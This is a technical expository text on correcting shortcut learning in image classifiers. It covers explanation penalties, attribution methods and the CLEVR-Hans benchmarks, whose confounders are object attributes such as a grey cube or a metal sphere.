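# Training penalties on symbolic concept explanations: telling a model which object attributes not to use

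## Shortcuts, explanations and corrections to explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "car", to a picture. Engineers supply labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Because the labels don't specify the reasons for the answers, training can produce a rule that labels the pictures correctly but has little to do with horses or cars. Explanatory interactive learning is a family of methods for repairing such rules. The model shows which parts of the input drove a prediction, a person corrects that explanation along with the label, and further training enforces the correction. In the early image methods, the person marked pixels. In 2021, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting proposed marking attributes of objects instead, such as colour or shape.

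### The Clever Hans effect

Hans was a German horse whose owner, a mathematics teacher, presented him as able to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Machine learning researchers use his name for models that reach correct answers through a cue nobody intended them to use.

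In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, and the classifier used the tag as evidence for "horse". Cutting the tag out weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network trained on the same collection based its horse predictions on the horse and rider, yet both models had excellent test accuracy. But the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the blank padding that the software adds to make pictures square.

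The tag is a confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of the true rule. In the study of causality, the word means only a common cause of two things. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that machine learning papers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" loosely for the same problem. It traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world; for example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. Models often rely on the confounder because it is easier to learn or less noisy than the true feature.

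People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on pictures held back from training. These come from the same source as the training pictures, so the confounder is correlated with the label in them too. If the true rule and the shortcut give the same label on every picture the source can produce, they have the same accuracy on every sample from it, however large. Only a picture on which they disagree, such as the tagged Ferrari, can separate them. The horse data were less extreme, since most horse pictures had no tag. The classifier had also learned to use riders and wooden hurdles, and its test score did not reveal these shortcuts.

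### Attribution

Without such a picture to hand, an engineer can ask which parts of the input drove the prediction. An attribution answers with a score for each input element. The simplest kind is the input gradient,

$$g_d = \frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_d},$$

where $x_d$ is the value of pixel $d$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$. It gives the rate at which the probability changes when the pixel changes slightly. Computing it takes about as much work as making one prediction. Its weakness is that it only describes small changes: when an image lies far from the boundary between two classes, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels that matter.

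Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works at a deeper level of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly some learned visual feature appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights the maps by their influence on the class and adds them up:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}.$$

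Here $F^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $y^c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of that score averaged over the $Z$ positions of the map. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the positions that raise the score. The result is a coarse heat map, with 14 by 14 cells for the standard networks of the time.

### The loop of explanation and correction

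Seeing the fault does not remove it. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a procedure that does both. They started from active learning, in which a model picks out the unlabelled examples it would gain most from and asks a person to label them. The person in that arrangement never learns why the model predicts what it does. Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations in both directions. One round goes as follows:

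1. The program selects an unlabelled example and predicts its label.
2. An explainer works out which components of the example, such as words or image patches, contributed to the prediction.
3. The user sees the example, the prediction and the explanation together.
4. The user supplies the correct label. If the prediction was right but the explanation was wrong, the user also lists the components that the model should not have used.
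5. The program converts that list into new training examples, adds them to the data and trains the model again.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. For step 2, Teso and Kersting used LIME, which varies the components of one example, records the classifier's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

The method differs from ordinary active learning in step 4. In ordinary active learning, the user gives the model a label, which corrects a wrong prediction. If the model is right for the wrong reasons, the label only confirms what it already predicted. For example, if the model recognizes a horse picture by its tag, the label "horse" does not correct its reliance on the tag.

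In step 5, the program makes counterexamples by copying the example, keeping the label and changing the component that the user rejected, for instance by filling it with random values. A horse with a scrambled tag is still labelled a horse, so the tag no longer helps predict the label. In a linear classifier, two such copies that both lie on the margin must receive the same score, so the weight vector must be orthogonal to the difference between them.

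Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a 4 by 4 patch in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training set the shade of the patch depended on the class, and in the test set it was random. Without corrections the network reached 48.2% accuracy on the test set. One counterexample per training image raised that to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%. The corrections came from a program that knew where the patches were, not from a person, and they were complete and free of mistakes for every image, so these results show the effect of perfect feedback.

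In a separate study, seventeen undergraduates watched recorded learning sessions on a toy task. The predictions were the same in all three sessions, but the explanations differed. With no explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% with explanations that settled on the true rule and fell to 12% with explanations that stayed wrong. Explanations can evidently help people notice a bad rule, but the study did not test whether people can then write good corrections.

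### A penalty on gradients in marked pixels

Two years earlier Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had put the correction directly into the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. The user fills in a feedback mask $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ where pixel $d$ of image $n$ should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

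The index $n$ runs over the training images, $d$ over pixels and $k$ over classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class of image $n$ and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters. The first term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The middle term, the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty, is the sum of the squared gradients of the summed log probabilities with respect to the pixels marked in the mask. The last term discourages large parameters. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. If the mask is all zeros, the middle term vanishes and training proceeds as usual.

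This feedback is negative, meaning that it marks what the model should not rely on. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels but decided against it, because a sound model can have small gradients on those pixels when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also chose a separate mask for each image over one mask for the whole dataset, because a pixel that is irrelevant in one image may matter in another.

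Decoy-MNIST, the main image experiment by Ross and colleagues, was the model for the clothing test described above. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers reached 98% accuracy on the training set and 96% on the test set. Ross and colleagues then added a 4 by 4 grey swatch in a random corner of every picture. In training, the swatch's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so the swatch alone was enough to identify the digit, but in the test set the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the swatches in the mask and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on plain MNIST.

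$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Engineers normally try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-back data, but this favours the wrong value when those data contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommended raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger than that, the labels stop affecting training and the model's predictions are no better than guesses.

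Another of their experiments tested how much feedback the penalty needs. They built tiny colour images in which two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, always gave the same answer. The network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising it for using the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, but this required marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough. They also tried a version without user feedback, in which the program masks the inputs that had the largest gradients and trains a new model. One repetition was enough on Decoy-MNIST, though someone still has to judge which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

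### Rewarding the right region

A user could instead mark what the model *should* rely on, which is positive feedback. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, took this route for visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Such models often ignore the picture: asked for the colour of some bananas, they answer "yellow" whatever the bananas look like. HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, uses records of which parts of a blurred picture people chose to sharpen before answering. It ranks the regions of the picture by human importance and again by the network's gradients, and adds the loss

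$$\sum_{(r',r)\in S}\big|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\big|$$

to the ordinary task loss. The $\alpha$ are the gradient scores, and $S$ holds the pairs in which people ranked $r$ above $r'$ and the network did the reverse. A ranking avoids the question of how large a gradient ought to be. With human data for about 6% of the training set, accuracy on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test, rose from 39.49% to 46.73%.

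The gain turned out to depend little on which regions were used. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained HINT with irrelevant and random regions. Accuracy was 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones, compared with 48.2% with human-marked regions and 40.1% for the untreated model. A loss that simply pushed every answer score towards zero on 1% of the data did at least as well. They concluded that all these treatments made the model forget the common answers of the training set. A rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from the content of the feedback, unless the same treatment with random feedback fails. The evidence for the 2017 penalty is stronger, because the choice of marked pixels in the colour experiment determined which rule the network learned.

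Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, later ran these methods side by side, adding ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | not available |
| No feedback | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
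| 2017 gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |

HINT did not help on the clothing pictures. Friedrich and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for using the right region does not stop it from also using the confounder. No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs. Friedrich and colleagues also scored how far each model's explanations fell on the confounder. On Decoy-MNIST, the 2017 penalty reduced that score from 23.1% to zero when they measured it with input gradients, which are what the penalty shrinks. When they measured it with LIME, the score only fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. A model may therefore still use the confounder even when the type of explanation targeted by the loss no longer shows it.

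### Regions and attributes

Corner patches suit all of these methods because the confounder occupies pixels that the true evidence does not. Friedrich and colleagues used only spatially separable confounders, to keep the evaluation controlled. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) opens with a story about a confounder that can't be separated spatially. A father on a motorway bridge with his son calls out whenever a sports car passes below. After ten minutes the boy points at an old red Volkswagen Beetle and shouts that it is a sports car, because all sports cars are red.

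A father who wants a boy to recognize a car by its shape and not its red color can't correct him by crossing out part of the picture, because the same pixels show both. Masking the car would forbid both attributes, and masking the road would not help. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting built their CLEVR-Hans benchmarks around confounders of this sort, and Friedrich and colleagues mention feedback in the form "Never base the decision on the shape of object X" as a possible alternative to masks. The question is then what a user can mark, and what a training penalty can act on, when the objection is to an attribute rather than a region.

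## Confounders that share pixels with the evidence: the CLEVR-Hans benchmarks

A mask over pixels can forbid a confounder only if the confounder has pixels of its own. To make this exact, let $C_n$ be the pixels of image $n$ that would change if someone changed the confounder and nothing else. Let $E_n$ be the pixels that would change if someone changed only the true feature. The confounder is separable if

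$$C_n \cap E_n = \varnothing$$

in every image, and inseparable if the two sets overlap. In the motorway story, the car's colour is inseparable from its shape.

The corner patch in Decoy-MNIST can be separated from the digit because the digit lies in the middle of the image. The lake behind a waterbird can also be separated from the bird for practical purposes, since the two meet only along the bird's outline.

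ColorMNIST consists of MNIST digits printed in colour, and in the training set colour is correlated with the digit. The same pixels show a digit's colour and its shape, so a mask over them hides both. A user might try to mask individual colour channels (red, green or blue) instead of whole pixels. But a red zero on a black background appears only in the red channel, so masking that channel would also hide the digit's shape.

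The same holds for a solid object in a rendered scene. A cube's colour covers its whole visible surface, and the outline and shading of that surface show that it is a cube. Material is a less obvious case, because metal differs from rubber mainly in its highlights and reflections, which take up only part of the surface. But these still lie on the object and would move if its shape changed, so material is inseparable from shape too.

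*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) compared five existing datasets with confounders, among them Decoy-MNIST and collections of plant and skin-lesion images. Only one of the five, ColorMNIST, had a confounder that shared pixels with the evidence.

### A heat map on the right digit

Stammer and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour, and tested it on digits whose colours had been shuffled or inverted. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 23% on the test set. With shuffled colours, a classifier that used only colour would get about 10% right, so the network may have made some use of shape, but not much.

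They then looked at a zero printed in the colour that the training set used for nines. The network classified it as a nine, and the Grad-CAM heat map covered the zero's strokes. A heat map over a corner patch would show the user what to mark as irrelevant, but this one covers the region the network should be using. Marking the strokes as irrelevant would hide the digit, and marking them as relevant would change nothing because the network already uses them.

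Counterexamples could help in principle. Someone could copy each digit in several colours and keep the label, but they would first have to know that colour was the problem, and the heat map doesn't show this. Stammer and colleagues also point to an earlier penalty on explanations, by Rieger and colleagues, which they describe as task-specific. They cite a final accuracy of 31% for it and call the improvement slight. But that figure comes from the version with inverted colours. If inverting gives every digit the colour of some other digit, a classifier that relied on colour alone would score 0% there. So 31% is still poor, but it can't be read as an eight-point gain over the 23%.

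### From CLEVR to CLEVR-Hans

A ColorMNIST image has a single object, and one instruction, "ignore colour", would repair every class. For harder cases, Stammer and colleagues turned to the scenes of *CLEVR* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), a collection of computer-generated pictures with questions about them. It was designed as a diagnostic test with few of the biases that let a model answer without reasoning. Each scene shows three to ten objects at random positions. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of rubber or metal, in one of eight colours, which gives 96 possible combinations. Because a program places the objects, every attribute of every object is on record.

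Stammer and colleagues deliberately reintroduced a bias into the CLEVR image generator. They dropped the questions and sorted scenes into classes by rules about the objects. For some classes, the generator used a narrow version of the rule for the training and validation images and the true rule for the test images. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, and CLEVR-Hans7 has those three plus four more. The table follows the description in Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting's dataset repository.

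| Class in CLEVR-Hans7 | Class in CLEVR-Hans3 | True rule | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is grey |
| 2 | 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is metal |
| 3 | – | a cyan object in front of two red objects | the cyan object is a small cube |
| 4 | – | at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one | none |
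| 5 | – | three spheres in the left half of the image | none |
| 6 | – | three metal cylinders in the right half | none |
| 7 | 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

In the test set, the large cube of class 1 takes a random colour, the small sphere of class 2 can be rubber or metal, and the cyan object of class 3 can have any shape and size. These confounders are all inseparable, because each is an attribute of an object that the true rule depends on.

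Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images, for totals of 9,000, 2,250 and 2,250 in CLEVR-Hans3 and 21,000, 5,250 and 5,250 in CLEVR-Hans7. The images are 320 by 480 pixels, but Stammer and colleagues shrank them to 128 by 128 before training.

The class rules limit what a user can sensibly tell the model. "Colour never matters" is true of classes 1 and 2 but false of the class with the blue and yellow spheres. "Material never matters" is false even within class 2, where the sphere's metal is a confounder but the cube's metal is part of the true rule. "Grey never matters" is safe in both datasets because no true rule includes grey.

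The larger set adds position and counting. Class 3 depends on which object stands in front, class 4 on a count of small objects, and classes 5 and 6 on three objects of one kind in one half of the picture. A tenth of class 5 images also have three metal cylinders in the right half, which is the complete rule of class 6, so a model has to learn that class 5's spheres take precedence. This overlap is equally common in training, validation and test images, so it makes the task harder without adding a confounder that disappears in the test set. In all other cases, an image may contain some of the objects from another class's rule but never all of them.

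The published description is inconsistent in two places. *Right for the Right Concept* says four classes in CLEVR-Hans7 are confounded, but it describes a difference between training and test images for only three, as does the repository. Both also give the rule for class 3 as a *small* cyan object in front of two red ones, but let the cyan object's size vary in the test set. Size therefore cannot be part of the true rule, so the table leaves it out.

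Later papers are not always reliable sources for the rules. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) gives the condition for class 1 as "a large, gray cube and a large cylinder", which includes the confounding colour, although it later explains that the cubes can be any colour in the test set. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) also includes the confounders in the rules above its example images, but labels those rules as confounded. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) states the class 1 rule correctly, without the colour.

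The versions of the data differ as well. *Neural Concept Binder* also uses a CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders, in which all three splits follow the same distribution, and *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* uses CLEVR-Hans7 without the class that depends on relative position. Comparing accuracies between papers therefore requires checking which version each one used.

### Reading the confounded validation gap

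Since the validation images keep the confounder and the test images remove it, the difference between the two accuracies is a measure of how much a model depends on it:

$$G = \text{accuracy}_{\text{validation}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{test}}.$$

The confounded validation gap is the difference between a model's high validation accuracy and its low test accuracy. Stammer and colleagues consider this gap fair grounds for assuming that the model relies on the confounders.

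It helps to work out how large the gap should be. Suppose a model assigns an image to class 1 only if the large cube is grey, and makes no other mistakes. If the eight colours are equally common in the test set, the model gets about one in eight of the class 1 images right, or slightly more, because a second large cube may happen to be grey. Its accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 is then roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{8} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 71\%.$$

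A model that requires a metal sphere for class 2 classifies about half of that class correctly, because half the spheres are metal, and its overall accuracy is about 83%. A model with both faults has an accuracy of about 54%.

Stammer and colleagues' plain convolutional network scored 99.6% on validation and 70.3% on test. The test score is close to the first figure given above, and the per-class results in the technical appendix to *Right for the Right Concept* support the comparison. The network classified 12% of class 1 correctly and assigned 71% of it to class 2. It classified 97% of class 2 and all of class 3 correctly. The grey cube caused most of the network's errors, while the metal sphere hardly affected it. The overall gap of 29 points doesn't show this difference, so the per-class accuracies are more informative than the average.

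A gap between validation and test accuracy can also have causes other than a confounder, such as errors in perception. A model that reads attributes off the image and then applies a rule will fail when it misreads them, even if the rule is correct. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) wrote the correct class rules into the model by hand, so the rules could not have come from the confounder. On CLEVR-Hans3 the model scored 98.2% on validation and 98.4% on test, so there was no gap. On CLEVR-Hans7 it scored 93.6% and 92.2%. Its errors must have another source, such as misread attributes or positions. A gap of one or two points on CLEVR-Hans7 is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

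The CLEVR-Hans3 generator kept each class's complete rule out of the other classes' images, but the written description doesn't specify whether this meant the true rule or the narrow one. If it excluded only the narrow rule, a large red cube could appear beside a large cylinder in a validation image labelled class 2. Similar training images would give a model good reason to treat grey as part of the rule, and the hand-written rules would often misfire on the validation images. Those rules did as well on the validation images as on the test images, so such cases must be rare or absent.

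Perception errors can lower accuracy by far more than a point or two. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) describes a system in which an image-captioning model lists the objects and a separate program learns rules from the lists. When the captioning model was trained on the 9,000 CLEVR-Hans3 training images, it listed every object correctly in 41.0% of the test images, and the rules learned from 250 examples reached 83.1% accuracy. After training on 70,000 ordinary CLEVR images, the figures were 93.4% and 100% with the same rule learner. Anyone who saw only the 83.1% score would suspect a confounder. A confounder may indeed explain part of the shortfall, since the smaller training set was also confounded, and the comparison can't separate the effect of confounding from that of size.

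Another possible cause is that the model never learned the true rule. A model that cannot represent "in front of" can still recognise class 3 of CLEVR-Hans7 by the small cyan cube, so it does well on validation and badly on test. A correction that stops it from using the cube's shape and size will not raise its test accuracy, because it has not learned the true rule. The gap between validation and test accuracy measures what the model loses without the confounder, which may be more than any correction can recover.

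A small gap doesn't prove that a model has learned the correct rule either. A model has no gap if it does equally badly on both sets, or if it recognises classes 2 and 3 of CLEVR-Hans3 correctly and assigns everything else to class 1. Every test image belongs to one of the three classes, so the second model would always be right without having learned anything about large cubes and cylinders. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) raises a separate objection, that CLEVR-Hans usually comes with labels for every attribute. A model trained on these labels gets its concepts from them, so the benchmark can't show whether it would have learned the right concepts without them.

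### Why grey is a weaker confounder among seven classes

The grey cube test is easier in CLEVR-Hans7 than in CLEVR-Hans3, even though CLEVR-Hans7 has more classes and harder rules. The plain network got 12% of the class 1 test images right on CLEVR-Hans3 and 43% on CLEVR-Hans7. A second model, which lists the objects' attributes before classifying the image, got 72% and 78% right.

Stammer and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how they generated the images. A large grey cube never appears together with a large cylinder outside class 1, but it may appear there on its own. CLEVR-Hans3 has 6,000 training images from other classes and CLEVR-Hans7 has 18,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of them contains a large grey cube. Among all training images with such a cube, the share that belongs to class 1 is then

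$$\frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000 + 600} \approx 83\% \quad\text{in CLEVR-Hans3,}\qquad \frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000 + 1{,}800} \approx 63\% \quad\text{in CLEVR-Hans7.}$$

A model that relies on the grey cube alone makes more training errors in the larger set, so training pushes it to use other features as well. It can still rely on the colour, however, because a large grey cube together with a large cylinder identifies class 1 perfectly in both sets.

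The explanation is plausible, but Stammer and colleagues did not test it. CLEVR-Hans7 also has more than twice as many training images, which could help by itself. They also report that all their models did better on every class the two datasets share, but their figures don't support this. The models did improve on the class with the grey cube, but the plain network fell from 97% to 88% on the class with the metal sphere.

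Averaging shrinks the gap further on CLEVR-Hans7. A model that classifies one in eight class 1 images correctly and makes no other errors loses about 29 points of accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3, where class 1 is a third of the test set, but only 12.5 points on CLEVR-Hans7, where class 1 is a seventh.

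## Explanations in terms of objects and attributes

A user can object to a cube's colour only if the model stores colour separately from shape. A plain convolutional network does not have to, because its features can mix everything visible at a position. Stammer and colleagues therefore built the model in two parts:

$$\hat z = h(x), \qquad \hat y = g(\hat z).$$

The concept module $h$ turns an image $x$ into an attribute table $\hat z$, with one row per object and one column per attribute value. The reasoning module $g$ turns the table into class probabilities $\hat y$. Because $g$ receives only the table, an explanation of its predictions can refer to cells such as "object 1, grey" instead of pixels.

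### From image features to slots

To fill in a row, the concept module must first group the parts of the image by object. It uses slot attention, which *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A convolutional network turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $f_1,\dots,f_N$, one for each position on a grid. Slot attention then distributes these over $K$ vectors called slots, $s_1,\dots,s_K$, each of which should represent one object.

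The slots start as random draws from a single normal distribution, whose mean and variance the model learns. Each round begins by scoring how well every position matches every slot:

$$M_{ik} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,\mathrm{key}(f_i)\cdot \mathrm{query}(s_k), \qquad a_{ik} = \frac{e^{M_{ik}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

Here key and query are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. The second formula is a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights. Its denominator sums over the slots, so the attention weights at each position add up to one across the slots. For example, if a position has scores of 3 and 1 for two slots, its attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

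The softmax runs over the slots, so one unit of attention at each position is divided among them, and a slot can gain attention there only if other slots lose it. In most attention mechanisms, the softmax runs over the inputs. Each slot would then divide one unit of attention among the positions, and all the slots could attend to the same large cube and leave out a small sphere.

The slots then collect information from their positions through a weighted mean:

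$$u_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{jk}}\,\mathrm{value}(f_i),$$

where value is another learned linear map. Dividing by the slot's total attention keeps a large object from producing a larger update than a small one. A small recurrent network combines $u_k$ with the old content of the slot, and the next round begins. Stammer and colleagues used ten slots, enough for the largest CLEVR scenes, and three rounds.

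All slots share the same parameters and differ only in their random starting values, so no slot can specialise in cubes or in the left half of the picture. If two slots started out identical, they would receive the same attention and updates, and would stay identical. Reordering the starting values reorders the final slots in the same way, so the order of the slots carries no information.

The weights $a_{ik}$ of one slot form an attention map, which shows the positions the slot draws on. In the examples that Locatello and colleagues show, the maps mix parts of several objects after the first round but separate the objects from the second round on. They measured this separation by comparing the maps with the true object outlines using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one. A model trained only to predict attributes, without object outlines, scored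 78.0%.

CLEVR scenes, which show solid objects on a plain floor, are easy to divide up. Locatello and colleagues expected the version of their method that learns without labels to struggle with more complicated backgrounds and textures. *FORLA* (2025) reports that recent work on harder images builds slot attention on the features of large pretrained models.

### From slots to a table

A small network, the same for every slot, predicts the attributes of the object in the slot. Each row of the table has three continuous cells for the object's position, with values between 0 and 1. The other cells are binary: three for shape, two for size, two for material and eight for colour. That makes 18 cells per object and 180 for ten slots. Locatello and colleagues also predict whether a slot holds an object, since most scenes have fewer than ten objects.

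Training this network requires a label for every attribute of every object. Neither the slots nor the labelled objects have a fixed order, so the training procedure uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total error. It then adjusts the network to reduce that error.

Stammer and colleagues trained the concept module in this way on the original CLEVR images, before it processed any CLEVR-Hans image. This required a lot of supervision, since each of the 70,000 CLEVR training images comes with a complete list of its objects, while ordinary training on CLEVR-Hans needs only one class label per image. Because grey cubes are no more common in CLEVR than cubes of other colours, the concept module could learn "grey" and "cube" as separate attributes.

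Stammer and colleagues made the table discrete before passing it on, by setting the largest value in each attribute group to 1 and the others to 0. If the colour outputs for an object are 0.6 for grey, 0.3 for blue and less for the rest, the table records only grey. This makes the table easy to read and leaves less room for concepts to carry hidden information in their exact values. The technical appendix lists shape, size and colour for this step but not material, so the material cells may have stayed continuous.

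Rounding also prevents training on class errors from correcting a wrong colour. A small change in the outputs usually leaves the largest one where it is, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. Stammer and colleagues describe the architecture as differentiable from end to end, but in these experiments only the reasoning module could learn from the class labels through the rounded cells. They assumed that the concept module was nearly perfect and applied their corrections to the reasoning module.

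The columns also limit what an explanation can mention. None of these 18 columns records the source tag in the horse photographs, so a user couldn't find the tag in the table or forbid it. The reasoning module couldn't use the tag either, unless it affected the values in other cells. This protects against confounders outside the vocabulary, but the protection comes from the choice of columns, not from a user's correction.

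### A classifier that ignores row order

The cube may be in row 1 of the table for one image and in row 7 for the next. A classifier that treats the rows differently would have to learn the class rule for every arrangement, so the reasoning module needs to give the same output regardless of row order.

A simple way to get one is to process each row separately, add up the results and classify the sum:

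$$g(\hat z) = \rho\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi(\hat z_k)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\rho$ are learned functions and $\hat z_k$ is row $k$. This is enough for "a large cube and a large cylinder", because $\phi$ can detect each object on its own and $\rho$ can check that both are present. "A cyan object in front of two red objects" is harder, because whether an object is in front depends on where the others are. The sum can in principle represent such rules too, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, found that networks of this kind underfit when the elements of a set interact.

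Their alternative, which Stammer and colleagues adopted, first lets the rows exchange information. In a self-attention block, every row receives a weighted combination of all the rows, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. Reordering the input rows reorders the output rows in the same way. After two such blocks, a learned query vector pools the rows into a single vector by attention. This pooling is a weighted sum, so the order of the rows doesn't affect the result. A final linear layer turns the vector into three or seven class scores.

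Attention is not the best choice for every problem with sets. Lee and colleagues trained networks to find the largest number in a set. A network that processed each element separately and added up the results had a mean error of 1.902, compared with 0.2085 for the attention-based Set Transformer. A network that took the maximum of the results instead of adding them did better still, at 0.1355. Stammer and colleagues mention that rule-based classifiers could replace the reasoning module if those classifiers can handle unordered sets.

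### Attributions over the table

The reasoning module is still a neural network, and its weights don't show which cells a prediction depends on. The input gradient could measure this, but it can be close to zero at inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

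Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. For the cell in row $k$ and column $j$ of the table, the attribution to class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{kj}(\hat z) = (\hat z_{kj} - \tilde z_{kj}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_c\big(\tilde z + \alpha(\hat z - \tilde z)\big)}{\partial \hat z_{kj}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the baseline and $g_c$ is the output for class $c$. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

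The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_{k,j} \mathrm{IG}_{kj}(\hat z) = g_c(\hat z) - g_c(\tilde z).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, then proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions. This dispute does not affect the formula or the sum.

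Stammer and colleagues used a table of zeros as the baseline, which stands for a scene without objects. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model assigns a score near zero. The table of zeros is a natural choice, but it can't meet this description for every class, because class probabilities must add up to one even for an empty table. With three classes, at least one has a probability of a third or more. An explanation for that class can only account for what the scene adds to this starting value.

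For the symbolic explanation, Stammer and colleagues keep only the positive attributions. Their published formula does the opposite. It contains $\min(\mathrm{IG}_j, 0)$, which keeps the negative values, while the sentence that introduces it asks for positive importance only. It also adds up the values over all cells, which would leave a single number for the whole scene. But the penalty in the technical appendix compares the explanation with the user's feedback cell by cell, so the intended form must be

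$$\hat e_{kj} = \max\big(\mathrm{IG}_{kj}(\hat z),\, 0\big).$$

The last step leads back to the image. Each row of the table comes from a slot, and each slot has an attention map. If $B_k$ is the map of slot $k$ and $t$ is a threshold, the heat map is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \begin{cases} B_k & \text{if } \max_j \hat e_{kj} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

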